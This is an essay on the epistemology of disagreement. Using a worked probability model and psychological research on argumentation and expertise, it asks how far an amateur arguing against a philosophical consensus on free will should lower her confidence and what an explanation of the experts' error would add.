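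Barnett thinks philosophers can sincerely defend a view without being convinced that it is true. He imagines Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism persuasive. (Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical.) Then most of her colleagues become dualists, who think the mind is not purely physical. Pat examines their new arguments and isn't impressed. Her confidence in physicalism should perhaps drop below 0.5, but it would be strange for her to start defending dualism just because it had become popular. Her own thinking still leads her to physicalism, so she can defend it sincerely while doubting that it is true.

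### Why a novice should think about it anyway

Pat is a professional, and her field gains something when she pursues an unpopular view. It is less clear that anyone gains from Nora's weeks of study. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson, 2022) compares a novice in Nora's position to an amateur baker who attempts a difficult dessert even though the celebrity cook Martha Stewart has offered to make it. If the aim is a good dessert, the amateur should let Stewart make it.

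Matheson answers that people who think a question through can gain things that an expert's word can't give them. One is understanding. A logic student may know from her professor that a rule is valid, and later see for herself why. Another is the ability to deal with new evidence. Suppose Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine only because a reliable source told him, and then hears that certain studies were badly flawed. He can't tell whether this matters, because he doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies. But if a philosopher publishes a new reply to Nora's argument, she will be able to see which step it attacks. Even people who fail to answer their question may come to understand the debate, and may learn some humility.

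Matheson says none of this is a reason not to defer, since people can defer to the experts and also work through the question themselves. But if their conclusion conflicts with expert opinion, they aren't justified in believing it.

It follows that Nora doesn't need an error theory to study her argument, publish it or defend it against objections. Plakias defends publishing work that one doesn't believe, but other philosophers hold that publishing a claim means asserting it, and that people should assert only what they believe. Nora could satisfy most of these critics by writing that the argument seems sound to her and that she can't find the mistake, both of which are true. She would need more, such as an explanation of the specialists' error, to say that she is 90% sure of the conclusion. She also has to make clear whether she is reporting her impression of the argument or her considered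 belief. For example, a friend deciding whether to have an operation needs to hear what she believes all things considered.

### Acting on a minority view

Someone who has to act can't always wait to find out who is right. Suppose Tomas, a farmer, notices cracks in the hillside above his barn and becomes 70% confident that it will collapse this winter. Three engineers examine the slope and tell him that it will hold. He can't say what they have missed, and after taking their opinions into account, he is only 5% confident that it will collapse. A collapse would kill his $200,000 herd. Moving the animals to safe pasture for the winter would cost $4,000.

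If he leaves the herd where it is, his expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000, or $10,000. Moving it costs $4,000, so he should move it, as he should whenever his credence is above $4,000 ÷ $200,000, or 2%. He doesn't need to believe that the engineers are wrong, let alone explain why, but he does need to use his considered credence. If moving the herd cost $60,000, his first impression of 0.7 would still favour it, because the expected loss would be $140,000. At his considered credence of 0.05, moving it would waste money, because the expected loss would still be only $10,000.

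A commenter on *Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should rarely use considered credences to make decisions. Suppose someone thinks her plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100, and she trusts both views equally. If she averages the chances and the payoffs separately, she gets a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on her view and $10 on the experts', which average $455.

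The second calculation is right, because the high chance and the high payoff belong to the same view of the world. But it still gives the experts' view half the weight, so it is also a considered judgement. It shows only that she should work out what each view implies before combining them. She also has to include what happens if she is wrong. Another commenter gives the example of a pilot who tries a landing method that 99% of pilots think unreasonable and could lose far more by being wrong than he would gain by being right.

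Sumner says that a 1% chance of nuclear war wouldn't noticeably move share prices but would still be a big concern. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size supports that concern, but it can also give weight to chances far smaller than 1%. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten trillion dollars is an expected loss of $10,000, and anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to make up for a tiny probability. If the stakes are infinite, any credence above zero outweighs every ordinary consideration.

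Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 0.1. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that he should therefore perhaps study theology to look for a way to obtain infinite value. Lewis replied that hardly any believers recommend this, so he should be modest about what follows from theism too. That is a reasonable answer about theology, but it doesn't limit such arguments in general.

Part of the problem is that nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, though the expected loss differs a thousandfold between them. At such odds, the precaution may be just as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. Tomas has neither problem, since engineers have some idea how often slopes like his collapse, and moving cattle doesn't cause landslides. There is no agreed point at which a credence becomes too small to act on, but the case for a precaution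 weakens as the probability becomes more of a guess.

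## Calculating how much an unexplained disagreement should lower confidence

The example of Tomas relied on the assumption that hearing from three engineers should lower his confidence from 70% to 5%. Probability theory can be used to calculate how far someone's confidence should fall, and how much of the drop an error theory would reverse. All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for free will, and some would be hard to measure for any subject.

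The calculation is easiest in odds. Odds of 1 to 1 are a credence of 50%. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour are a credence of 80%, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### From even odds to 32%

Suppose Nora gives the claim even odds before she hears the argument or learns what philosophers think, and that specialists reject a true claim of this kind 5% of the time and a false one 95% of the time. Their rejection is then 19 times as likely if the claim is false, so it divides her odds that the claim is true by 19. If she knew only their opinion, her credence would be 5%.

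After weeks of checking, Nora thinks her argument leaves only a 1% chance that she is wrong, so at face value it favors her view by 99 to 1. Including it brings her odds to 99 ÷ 19, or about 5.2 to 1, and her credence to 84%. On these figures, she can be fairly confident that the specialists are wrong without having any idea why.

But false conclusions can have convincing arguments too. Suppose Nora would find an argument like this compelling 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Then finding it compelling multiplies her odds by only 9, which brings them to 9 ÷ 19, a credence of 32%. She should therefore think the philosophers are probably right.

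The two results differ only in the weight given to the argument. Using 99 means assuming that Nora has judged the argument correctly, while using 9 allows for the chance that she hasn't. A conciliationist will insist on 9, because the philosophers' dispute is about whether she has judged it correctly.

### What an error theory adds

The 5% already covers every way specialists might reject a truth, including fashion, biased hiring and bad luck. Nora doesn't have to name one of these to take it into account. An error theory helps her only if it shows that such a mistake is more likely than usual on this question.

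Suppose she learns that philosophy departments prefer to hire compatibilists. If her conclusion is true, this raises the chance that specialists would reject it from 5% to 50%. The chance that they would reject it if it were false is still 95%. Their rejection now divides her odds by 1.9 instead of 19, and her credence is 83%.

If she gives the theory only 30% credence, the chance that specialists would reject a true claim is (0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 5%), or 18.5%. Their rejection then divides her odds by about 5.1, which leaves her credence in the claim at 64%. If the theory is a mere guess and she gives it 5% credence, it raises her credence in the claim only from 32% to 41%.

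Even a perfect error theory can only restore Nora's confidence to the 90% that her argument supports by itself, because explaining the specialists' mistake doesn't strengthen her argument. If they would have rejected the conclusion just as often whether it was true or false, their rejection isn't evidence either way.

Nora also has to avoid counting her argument twice. Her argument makes it more likely that the philosophers have rejected a truth, which biased hiring would help to explain, so on these figures her credence in the hiring theory should rise from 30% to 63%. But her final credence of 64% in her conclusion already reflects this. If she put the 63% back into the calculation as though it were new evidence of bias, she would get 76%, which is too high because it counts her argument a second time.

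If her argument is strong enough, she doesn't need an explanation of the experts' error. Suppose her evidence were a proof that a computer program had checked line by line, worth 1,000 to 1. Her odds would be about 53 to 1 and her credence 98%. That ratio is demanding, though, because false claims could pass the check no more than once in a thousand times. If they passed 1% of the time, perhaps because the program had checked a slightly different statement from the disputed one, the proof would be worth at most 100 to 1, and her credence would be about 84%.

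| Nora's evidence | Argument multiplies her odds by | Rejection divides her odds by | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument at face value | 99 | 19 | 84% |
| Argument, allowing for her own mistakes | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| The same, with an error theory she is sure of | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| The same, with an error theory she gives 30% credence | 9 | 5.1 | 64% |
| Checked proof, no error theory | 1,000 | 19 | 98% |

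### The general condition

The rule behind all these results is:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the argument ÷ strength of the experts' rejection

Someone without an explanation for the experts' error can still think a claim is more likely than not if the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the argument exceed the strength of the experts' rejection. If Nora starts from even odds, her argument has to favor the claim by more than 19 to 1. To stay at 90% confidence, she needs odds of 9 to 1 after dividing by 19 to account for the rejection, so her argument has to favor the claim by 171 to 1.

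If she finds good arguments compelling 90% of the time, then to stay more than 50% confident she must find bad ones compelling less than 4.7% of the time. To stay 90% confident, the limit is about 0.5%. These limits would barely change if she found every good argument compelling. Her confidence depends mostly on how often bad arguments persuade her, which researchers have measured for some kinds of reasoning.

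The result also depends on Nora's starting probability. If she had initially given the claim a 10% chance of being true, the ordinary argument would leave her at 5%, while the checked proof would still leave her at 85%. If her starting probability already reflects what she has heard about expert opinion, she will count that opinion twice.

### Copied opinions and unseen arguments

The 5% and 95% describe the specialists' overall verdict, and the value of that verdict depends on how they reached it. Suppose each specialist is a weak guide, who rejects a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. One rejection divides Nora's odds by 1.5. Ten independent rejections divide them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which lowers her confidence to 14%. But if eight of the ten took their opinion from the other two, only two rejections are independent, so her odds are divided by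 2.25 and her confidence falls only to 80%.

The same arithmetic suggests that the answers to Nora's survey were not independent. For every hundred philosophers, about 33 more disagreed with her than agreed. If each were an independent guide of this quality, a hundred of them would divide her odds by about 650,000, and hardly anyone thinks a survey can settle free will that firmly. Either philosophers share many of their influences, or each of them is barely better than chance on this question. The survey of a divided profession may well be weaker evidence than 19 to 1 against her. If it is only 5 to 1, Nora can be 64% confident in her view without explaining why the other philosophers are wrong.

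Experts are more likely to reject a true claim if they have never seen the argument that establishes it. Suppose the chance that they would reject a true claim is therefore 40% instead of 5%. Their rejection then divides the outsider's odds by about 2.4, so an argument that would otherwise give her odds of 9 to 1 leaves her 79% confident. Suppose she then shows them the argument, and they would change their minds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Her confidence rises to 97% if they change their minds and falls to 46% if they study the argument and still reject its conclusion.

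Nora's position is weaker because her specialists have known her argument for decades. If the argument establishes its conclusion, people who have studied it closely should be especially unlikely to reject that conclusion. If that lowers the chance that they would reject a correct conclusion from 5% to 2%, her credence would be 16%.

### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Using 9 instead of 99 means relying on the fact that Nora finds the argument compelling, rather than on the argument itself. This is close to calibrationism, the view that people should set their confidence by how reliable they can expect to be. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) builds the view from two principles. The first is that a pilot's credence in his answer should match how often he expects to be right, so a pilot who expects to be right 60% of the time should have a credence of 0.6. The second is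 Independence.

Schoenfield uses the example of a cocky pilot in Aisha's position to show why calibrationists need Independence. The pilot reasons that he has enough fuel and that he concluded he does, so this must be one of the times when a pilot at that altitude gets the answer right.

Simple calibrationism also ignores how likely a claim was to be true to begin with. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that it relies on this mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 claims of some kind are true, and someone judges such claims correctly 90% of the time. She will accept 9 of the true ones and 99 of the false ones. A claim she accepts has only about an 8% chance of being true, but under simple calibrationism she should be 90% confident in it.

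Nora's calculation avoids this mistake because it includes her starting odds. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* applies the same reasoning to eyesight. Someone is 80% confident that a wall is red before she looks at it. She sees red, then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. She should go back to 80%, not to 50%.

Roger White's criticism is harder to avoid. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), he asks whether people should regard their own beliefs as an outsider would, like the readings of a thermometer. If they should, it seems nobody can trust her own conviction over someone else's without prior reason to think herself more reliable, although he suggests this may be less of a problem than it seems. He considers a rule that a person's credence in any conclusion she reaches should equal her prior expected reliability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia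 of Philosophy notes, he points out that the evidence plays no part in this rule. The rule would allow two people with the same record to be equally confident in opposite conclusions from the same evidence, even if one had studied it well and the other badly.

Schoenfield objects that this makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose someone has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins, at least in the morning after coffee. She sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Her good record doesn't make it rational to be confident in that conclusion.

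Calibrationists can try to account for the evidence by applying the reliability figure to whatever the evidence supports. Suppose a pilot who is 60% reliable misreads his gauges and concludes that he has enough fuel. He should be 60% confident that he has enough if the figure applies to his judgement, but 60% confident that he doesn't if it applies to the evidence. Schoenfield says Christensen's view is closest to this second version, and *Respecting All The Evidence* proposes a principle called Evidential Calibration. But the pilot doesn't know that he has misread the gauges, so he can't knowingly follow a rule that depends on reading them correctly.

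In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) argues that these rules are answers to different questions. He compares "correctly multiply 5 and 6" with "make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6". Someone who makes a mistake may have followed only the second instruction. Similarly, if a glass contains petrol but a man has good reason to think it contains gin, he ought to drink from it in one sense and ought not to in another. Bradley holds that each of the rival principles is true for its own sense of "ought".

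To decide how confident to be, Nora needs a rule that she can follow without already knowing whether her argument is sound. That favours the 9 over the 99. She should base the figure on her record with arguments like this one rather than arguments of every kind, because she may often accept bad arguments in metaphysics and very rarely in arithmetic. Her credence then depends on the argument's quality as far as she can recognise it, which answers part of White's criticism. A steadfast writer will say that the quality should affect her credence even when she can't recognise it.

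### Whether a judgement replaces the evidence behind it

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues against the assumption that once people have made a judgement, the evidence behind it no longer counts separately. He explains "screening" with a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints add nothing. If judgements screen evidence in this way, Nora's argument adds nothing once she has taken into account that she finds it compelling.

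This would prevent her from counting the argument twice, but Weatherson thinks it is false. Suppose two peers reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Their judgements may cancel out, but the evidence remains and can break the tie in favour of the person who read it correctly. An example in Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* makes this plausible. A detective learns that a drug has made his conclusions about murder cases no more reliable than coin flips. He shouldn't infer that the suspect's guilt is no longer the best explanation of the fingerprints and testimony, because the drug doesn't affect what best explains them.

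Weatherson has several further objections:

- **The tired doctor.** If evidence about people's reliability can lower their confidence, it should also be able to raise it. Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours, thinks that a drug is probably right for a patient but that she should order more tests first. She knows that doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious. Weatherson thinks it would be terrible medicine for her to skip the tests for that reason.
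- **The regress.** If a judgement replaces the evidence, a second judgement about the first should replace the first, and so on without end.
- **The baseball fan.** One way to stop the regress is to allow only judgements that people would still endorse after taking into account that they had made them. Weatherson imagines a slightly overconfident baseball fan who should always be a little closer to 50% than he is. The only credences that would survive this test are 0, 0.5 and 1, yet he plainly ought to be able to think that the stronger team will probably win.

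The example of Helen is the least convincing. She could become more confident in the drug and still order the tests, because a wrong prescription might do serious harm.

The regress is a problem for Nora, since the 10% chance of a bad argument persuading her is only her own estimate. She can allow for some uncertainty about it. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the average is 10% and her argument is still worth 9 to 1. But she may also be bad at making such estimates, and at some point she has to rely on a judgement she hasn't checked. Weatherson would ask why she shouldn't rely on her original judgement of the argument instead. A reasonable answer is that she has a specific reason to doubt that judgement, since the specialists reject the argument's conclusion.

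Weatherson himself says that a friend's refusal to draw the same inference is enough, in most cases, to make one's belief unjustified. The exceptions are inferences so basic that people can make them without first having reason to trust them, such as concluding that something is true because it is not false. The step that compatibilists dispute in Nora's argument doesn't look that basic, so it probably isn't an exception.

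The usual rules of probability also raise a problem for the calculation as a whole. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers a pilot who knows before take-off what any set of gauge readings would show about her fuel. At that point, she regards the later condition of her brain as irrelevant to what the readings show. Under the usual rules, she should therefore ignore a later warning that thin air has impaired her reasoning. Weatherson notes that those rules also require certainty about every truth of mathematics, so they leave no room for reasonable doubt about a difficult sum. Nora's calculation is therefore a rough guide for someone who knows that her own reasoning might be faulty, not a description of how a perfect reasoner would think.

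### Hanson's argument about where beliefs begin

Nora might say that she and the philosophers have different priors, meaning the credence each had before taking the evidence into account. If so, they could agree about every argument and still reach different conclusions.

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, the best-known result in this area, doesn't rule this out. The theorem, as Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), is that people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability can't knowingly disagree if they have the same priors and common knowledge of each other's opinions. Nora could deny that she has the same prior as the philosophers. There is also no common knowledge, because they have never heard of her. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* adds that the case for common priors supports only the claim that rational people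 use the same prior, not the claim that they all know what it is.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to show that people can't reasonably keep different priors unless they also disagree about how they came to have them. He makes three main assumptions:

1. Everyone has a prior and updates it by the rules of probability.
2. Each person also has a "pre-prior", which represents her beliefs about how she and others came to have the priors they do. Different people can have different pre-priors.
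3. Each person's prior must match what she would get by starting from her pre-prior and then learning which priors she and everyone else had received. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.

He applies these assumptions to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior for a finite universe is 0.8 and the second's is 0.3. By the third assumption, the first must think a finite universe 80% likely in the situation where they received those priors, and 30% likely in the situation where they received each other's. The first astronomer must therefore believe that he was more likely to receive the higher prior if the universe was finite than if it was infinite. He cannot think that swapping their priors would make no difference to how likely a finite universe is, because 0.8 would then have to equal 0.3.

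Each person must therefore believe that her own prior tends to follow the truth, and that other people's priors do so only to the extent that they correlate with hers. Hanson thinks ordinary accounts of where beliefs come from rarely support this. If a brother is more optimistic than his sister because of the genes he happened to inherit, he has no reason to think he inherited them because optimism was correct.

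Hanson's argument is the closest thing to a formal argument that Nora needs an explanation of the philosophers' error. If she disagrees with them because her prior is different, she has to believe that whatever gave her that prior was more reliable than whatever gave them theirs. That belief is a general explanation of their error, and Hanson thinks she needs some basis for it.

A steadfast critic would reject the third assumption. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* roughly describes the condition as requiring people to treat facts about how they were created as evidence. The critic can reply that a prior should be judged by whether it is reasonable, not by how someone came to have it. On this view, a person whose upbringing gave her a sensible prior needn't abandon it because a different upbringing would have given her a foolish one. The post says that Hanson's argument isn't clearly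 right but deserves careful consideration.

Another critic might deny that rational people's priors have to agree. Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not, in practice, their own probabilities. Hanson answers in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that probabilities and preferences mean different things, so people aren't free to choose their probabilities. That seems right about the size of the universe, since neither astronomer's prior affects it.

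Hanson's argument is also about people who never make mistakes in reasoning. The astronomers differ only in their priors, but Nora and the philosophers may disagree because one side has misjudged a step. If so, she could accept everything Hanson says about priors and still not know which side made the mistake.

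## How well outsiders can tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound

Nora's confidence should depend largely on how often the arguments she finds decisive are sound. Nobody has measured this for amateurs reading philosophy, but psychologists have measured something similar for puzzles with known answers.

### Puzzles with demonstrable answers

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis studied groups solving mathematical problems, a kind of task with "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". On their account, someone can demonstrate an answer to a group if the members share a system such as arithmetic, they have enough information, those who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it. On such problems a single member with the right answer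 usually persuades the rest, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

Groups may reason well because the best argument wins or because the person with the right answer sounds surest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, then showed each student a printed argument from an earlier participant. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read a sound argument for the right one, and 18 (45%) led to a switch. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the tempting wrong one, and nobody switched.

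A second experiment, with 215 people online, used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Only 19 people answered yes for the right reason, and none of them changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading the sound argument.

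In a follow-up, Trouche and colleagues asked participants whether a married person was looking at another married person. This change made the previously sound argument invalid, though it still sounded much the same. It misled only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly, so people seem to have followed the logic rather than the wording.

On the earlier calculation, Nora can stay more than 50% confident only if bad arguments persuade her less than about 4.7% of the time. The people who resisted the bad arguments in these experiments seem to meet that standard, but they had already solved the puzzle. Most of the others had thought of a bad argument themselves and been persuaded by it before the experimenters showed them anything. Their average confidence in the wrong answer was 75%, and 35% of them chose the top of the scale, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about."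 In another follow-up, 29 of 50 people who had started with a wrong answer kept it after reading the good argument and the bad one together.

People who have found a proof are hard to mislead, but they may feel only slightly surer than people who mistakenly think they have found one.

### One person against the group

The third experiment comes closest to Nora's situation. Students at a Swiss university solved the puzzle about Linda alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% got it right, and after the discussion 63% did. In 11 groups at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, one person persuaded everyone else, even though the others had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The person who was right was often not the most confident member. (Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected a member's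 correct answer, because it had objected, reasonably enough, that a widow may be neither married nor unmarried.)

Those five students had no error theory when they began, and they were right to trust their argument. They are among the best examples a defender of the steadfast view could use. But they persuaded people within minutes, while Nora's argument has not persuaded most philosophers in decades. If it were a demonstration of the same kind, the specialists should have accepted it by now.

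Nora would probably be too pessimistic if she answered that people hardly ever change their minds, however good the argument. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in several countries to estimate how much discussion improves performance on a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Every sample underestimated the improvement, including a sample of psychologists who study reasoning. According to *Due deference to denialism*, discussion raises performance from around 10% correct to 70%. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

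None of these participants had published a view on the puzzle or built a career on it. Some philosophers have done so on free will, which might make them slower to concede. The experiments also included no experts, so we can't learn from them how often an amateur who disagrees with a profession is right.

### When the truth doesn't win

Good arguments persuade less often as answers become harder to demonstrate. Trouche and colleagues repeated the group experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which someone had the right answer adopted it. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's profits, only 8 of 13 did. The children who were right could justify their answer, but their groups often sided with more confident classmates. Adults do this too. In an earlier experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs of people worked on easy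 mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

Problems that require people to infer a rule from examples are even harder, since a rule can fit all the evidence so far and still be false. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups found correct rules only about as well as the second-best individual, but they were as good as the best at avoiding rules that the evidence had ruled out. If this holds more widely, a lone critic has a better chance of showing that the majority's view conflicts with the evidence than of showing that her own view is true.

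People also tend to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports two studies in which groups judged arguments with factual content modestly better than individuals did. Nora had no strong view about free will when she found her argument, so this bias is slightly less likely to have misled her.

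The exceptions that matter most for Nora are problems on which specialists have disagreed. Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments for and against the standard answers to several reasoning problems. The argument for the standard answer persuaded more people on most problems, but not on those about base rates, some of which experts had argued about for years. Trouche and colleagues find it unsurprising that untrained people can't pick out the better argument in such cases. They add that people throughout history have defended wrong physical theories with very good reasons.

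Free will looks like one of these cases. Nora can show that her conclusion follows from her premises, and compatibilists would agree. But they reject her premise about control, and philosophers have no shared system for proving or disproving it. The encouraging results therefore apply to the step from her premises to her conclusion, which nobody disputes.

### People who reject a scientific consensus

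Other research measures how much dissenters know. Dolan (2022), *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*, summarises five studies that Nicholas Light and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2022. In the first two, 3,249 American adults each rated how far they supported or opposed the scientific consensus on one of seven subjects, such as vaccination, evolution, nuclear power or genetically modified food. They also rated their own understanding of the subject from "vague" to "thorough", then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have eight legs. The more strongly people opposed the consensus, the better they thought they understood the subject and the worse they tended to do on the test.

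The stronger opponents sincerely overestimated themselves. In the third study, where 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average, they tended to earn less as a result. Two later studies, with 501 and 695 people, found similar patterns for willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine and for attitudes to policies against the disease.

The pattern has exceptions. Light and colleagues didn't find it for climate change, and The Psychologist notes that an earlier study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues found it for genetically modified food but found no significant effect for climate change. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found the reverse for self-rated knowledge. People who thought they knew more about genetically modified food or global warming were more likely to agree with the scientists. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science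 have self-confidence in their understanding* suggests a partial explanation, since strong supporters of science may be as sure of their understanding as strong opponents.

The main difficulty for someone like Nora is that these studies don't show why people rejected the consensus. Steven Sloman, one of Light's co-authors, told Brown University (2022) that many people's sense of what is true depends more on the people around them than on scientists' work. If so, many opponents of vaccines have deferred to the wrong people rather than followed an argument of their own. The studies also compare groups, so they provide little evidence about the rare dissenter who would do well on the test.

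They do give Nora a reason to distrust her feeling that she understands the debate. She can check that feeling by trying to state the main compatibilist replies to her argument and asking a compatibilist whether she has them right. If she can't state them correctly, she has no good basis for saying that they fail.

### How much people move when others disagree

Steadfast writers and conciliationists disagree about how far people should move towards other opinions, and psychologists have studied how far people actually move. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a quantity such as the calories in an orange, sees other people's estimates, and can then revise her own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found across several studies that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that advisers could lose a good reputation more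 easily than gain one. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls the underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in the field, although averaging the estimates usually works best.

Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This can make them less accurate than if they took a plain average, especially when they have many advisers. Suppose everyone is equally accurate, their errors are independent, and a person always gives her advisers 30% of the total weight. With one adviser, her typical error is 76% of what it would be if she ignored the advice, and a plain average would reduce it only to 71%. With eight advisers, her error falls only to 71%, but a plain average would reduce it to 33%.

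Nora disagrees with a whole profession, so if she is like these participants, she will probably move much too little towards the philosophers' view. But the experiments don't fit her case very well. Participants usually see only the adviser's number, and they may underweight it because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, whereas Nora can read the philosophers' reasons. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that underweighting advice may also be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can do serious harm. This concern applies more to salesmen than to philosophers, who gain nothing if Nora believes in free will.

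### Judging experts instead of arguments

If outsiders are poor judges of difficult arguments, perhaps they should judge people instead. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a similar view in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares three ways of approaching a controversial question: accepting what the experts say, weighing the evidence and arguments oneself, and giving up on finding an answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend the second, but Huemer argues that the other two are usually better for someone who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. Since philosophers are divided about free will, he might well advise Nora to suspend judgement instead of becoming a compatibilist.

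Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reached a similar conclusion from experience in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and was convinced. Then the rebuttals convinced him, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He realised that someone who knew more than he did could argue him into almost anything. If false arguments in a field would convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep his earlier beliefs. In the earlier calculation, Nora's argument would then multiply her odds by 1 instead of 9.

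Alexander still trusted his own reasoning in most cases, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He was glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, because they sometimes discover things.

I think Nora can judge her argument better than an ordinary reader can judge Velikovsky's, because hers has only a few premises, all of which she can examine, while his rests on many claims about ancient texts that such a reader can't check. Alexander's experience suggests that she could test her conviction by reading the best compatibilist reply. If she finds it just as convincing as the original argument, her conviction mostly reflects what she read last. If she still finds the original more convincing, that is some evidence that it is sound, though 29 of the 50 people who saw both arguments about Linda were still wrong.

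Huemer's advice works only if outsiders can recognise experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that in lasting disputes they often can't. He discusses five signs of a trustworthy expert that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 2001:

1. The expert answers opponents better than they answer her.
2. Other experts agree with her.
3. People qualified to assess experts think well of her, as her credentials may show.
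4. She has no interests or biases that would distort her judgement.
5. She has a good track record.

Levy thinks these are good signs and that people already use them, but he objects that reading them correctly takes expertise. A practised debater can beat a real scientist in front of an audience that doesn't know the subject. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they merely copied one another, but scientists have to rely on each other all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do it too much. Credentials help little when both sides have them.

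Track records can also be hard for outsiders to judge, even though they look easier to check than arguments. A driver can tell that her new brakes work without knowing whether the old ones needed replacing. Specialists may disagree even about the past. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions.

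On Levy's view, people use the signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor's credentials, and someone who trusts a climate sceptics' institute will trust the experts it promotes. Both may be using the signs conscientiously. *Misplaced trust in expertise* makes the related point that many people with false beliefs during the pandemic still trusted experts such as Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 2008, or Robert Malone, who had done pioneering work on mRNA vaccines.

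Levy's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how often outsiders choose the wrong expert. There is some evidence that outsiders can judge arguments better with help. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors judged an expert witness's arguments more accurately when a lawyer's cross-examination directed their attention to the quality of his studies.

Levy's pessimism also leaves deference easier than dissent. He accepts that a near-consensus is a strong reason to believe something, and an outsider can usually find out whether one exists. Finding out whether the consensus formed for bad reasons, as an error theory requires, is much harder.

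### What an outsider's error theory is worth

Nora's possible explanations of the philosophers' mistake are all judgements of the kind Levy distrusts. She might say that departments prefer to hire compatibilists, which is a judgement about bias, or that compatibilists copied their teachers, which is a judgement about whether they relied on each other too much. She could easily find such an explanation convincing when it was false.

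Suppose she starts with 5% credence in the hiring theory, then reads a persuasive case for it. If she would find such a case persuasive 80% of the time when the theory is true and 60% when it is false, her credence rises only to about 7%. With the earlier figures, this raises her credence in her conclusion about free will from 41% to 43%. If false theories persuaded her only 5% of the time, her credence in that conclusion would rise to 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show that an error theory is worth little unless the person who holds it is good at judging such theories.

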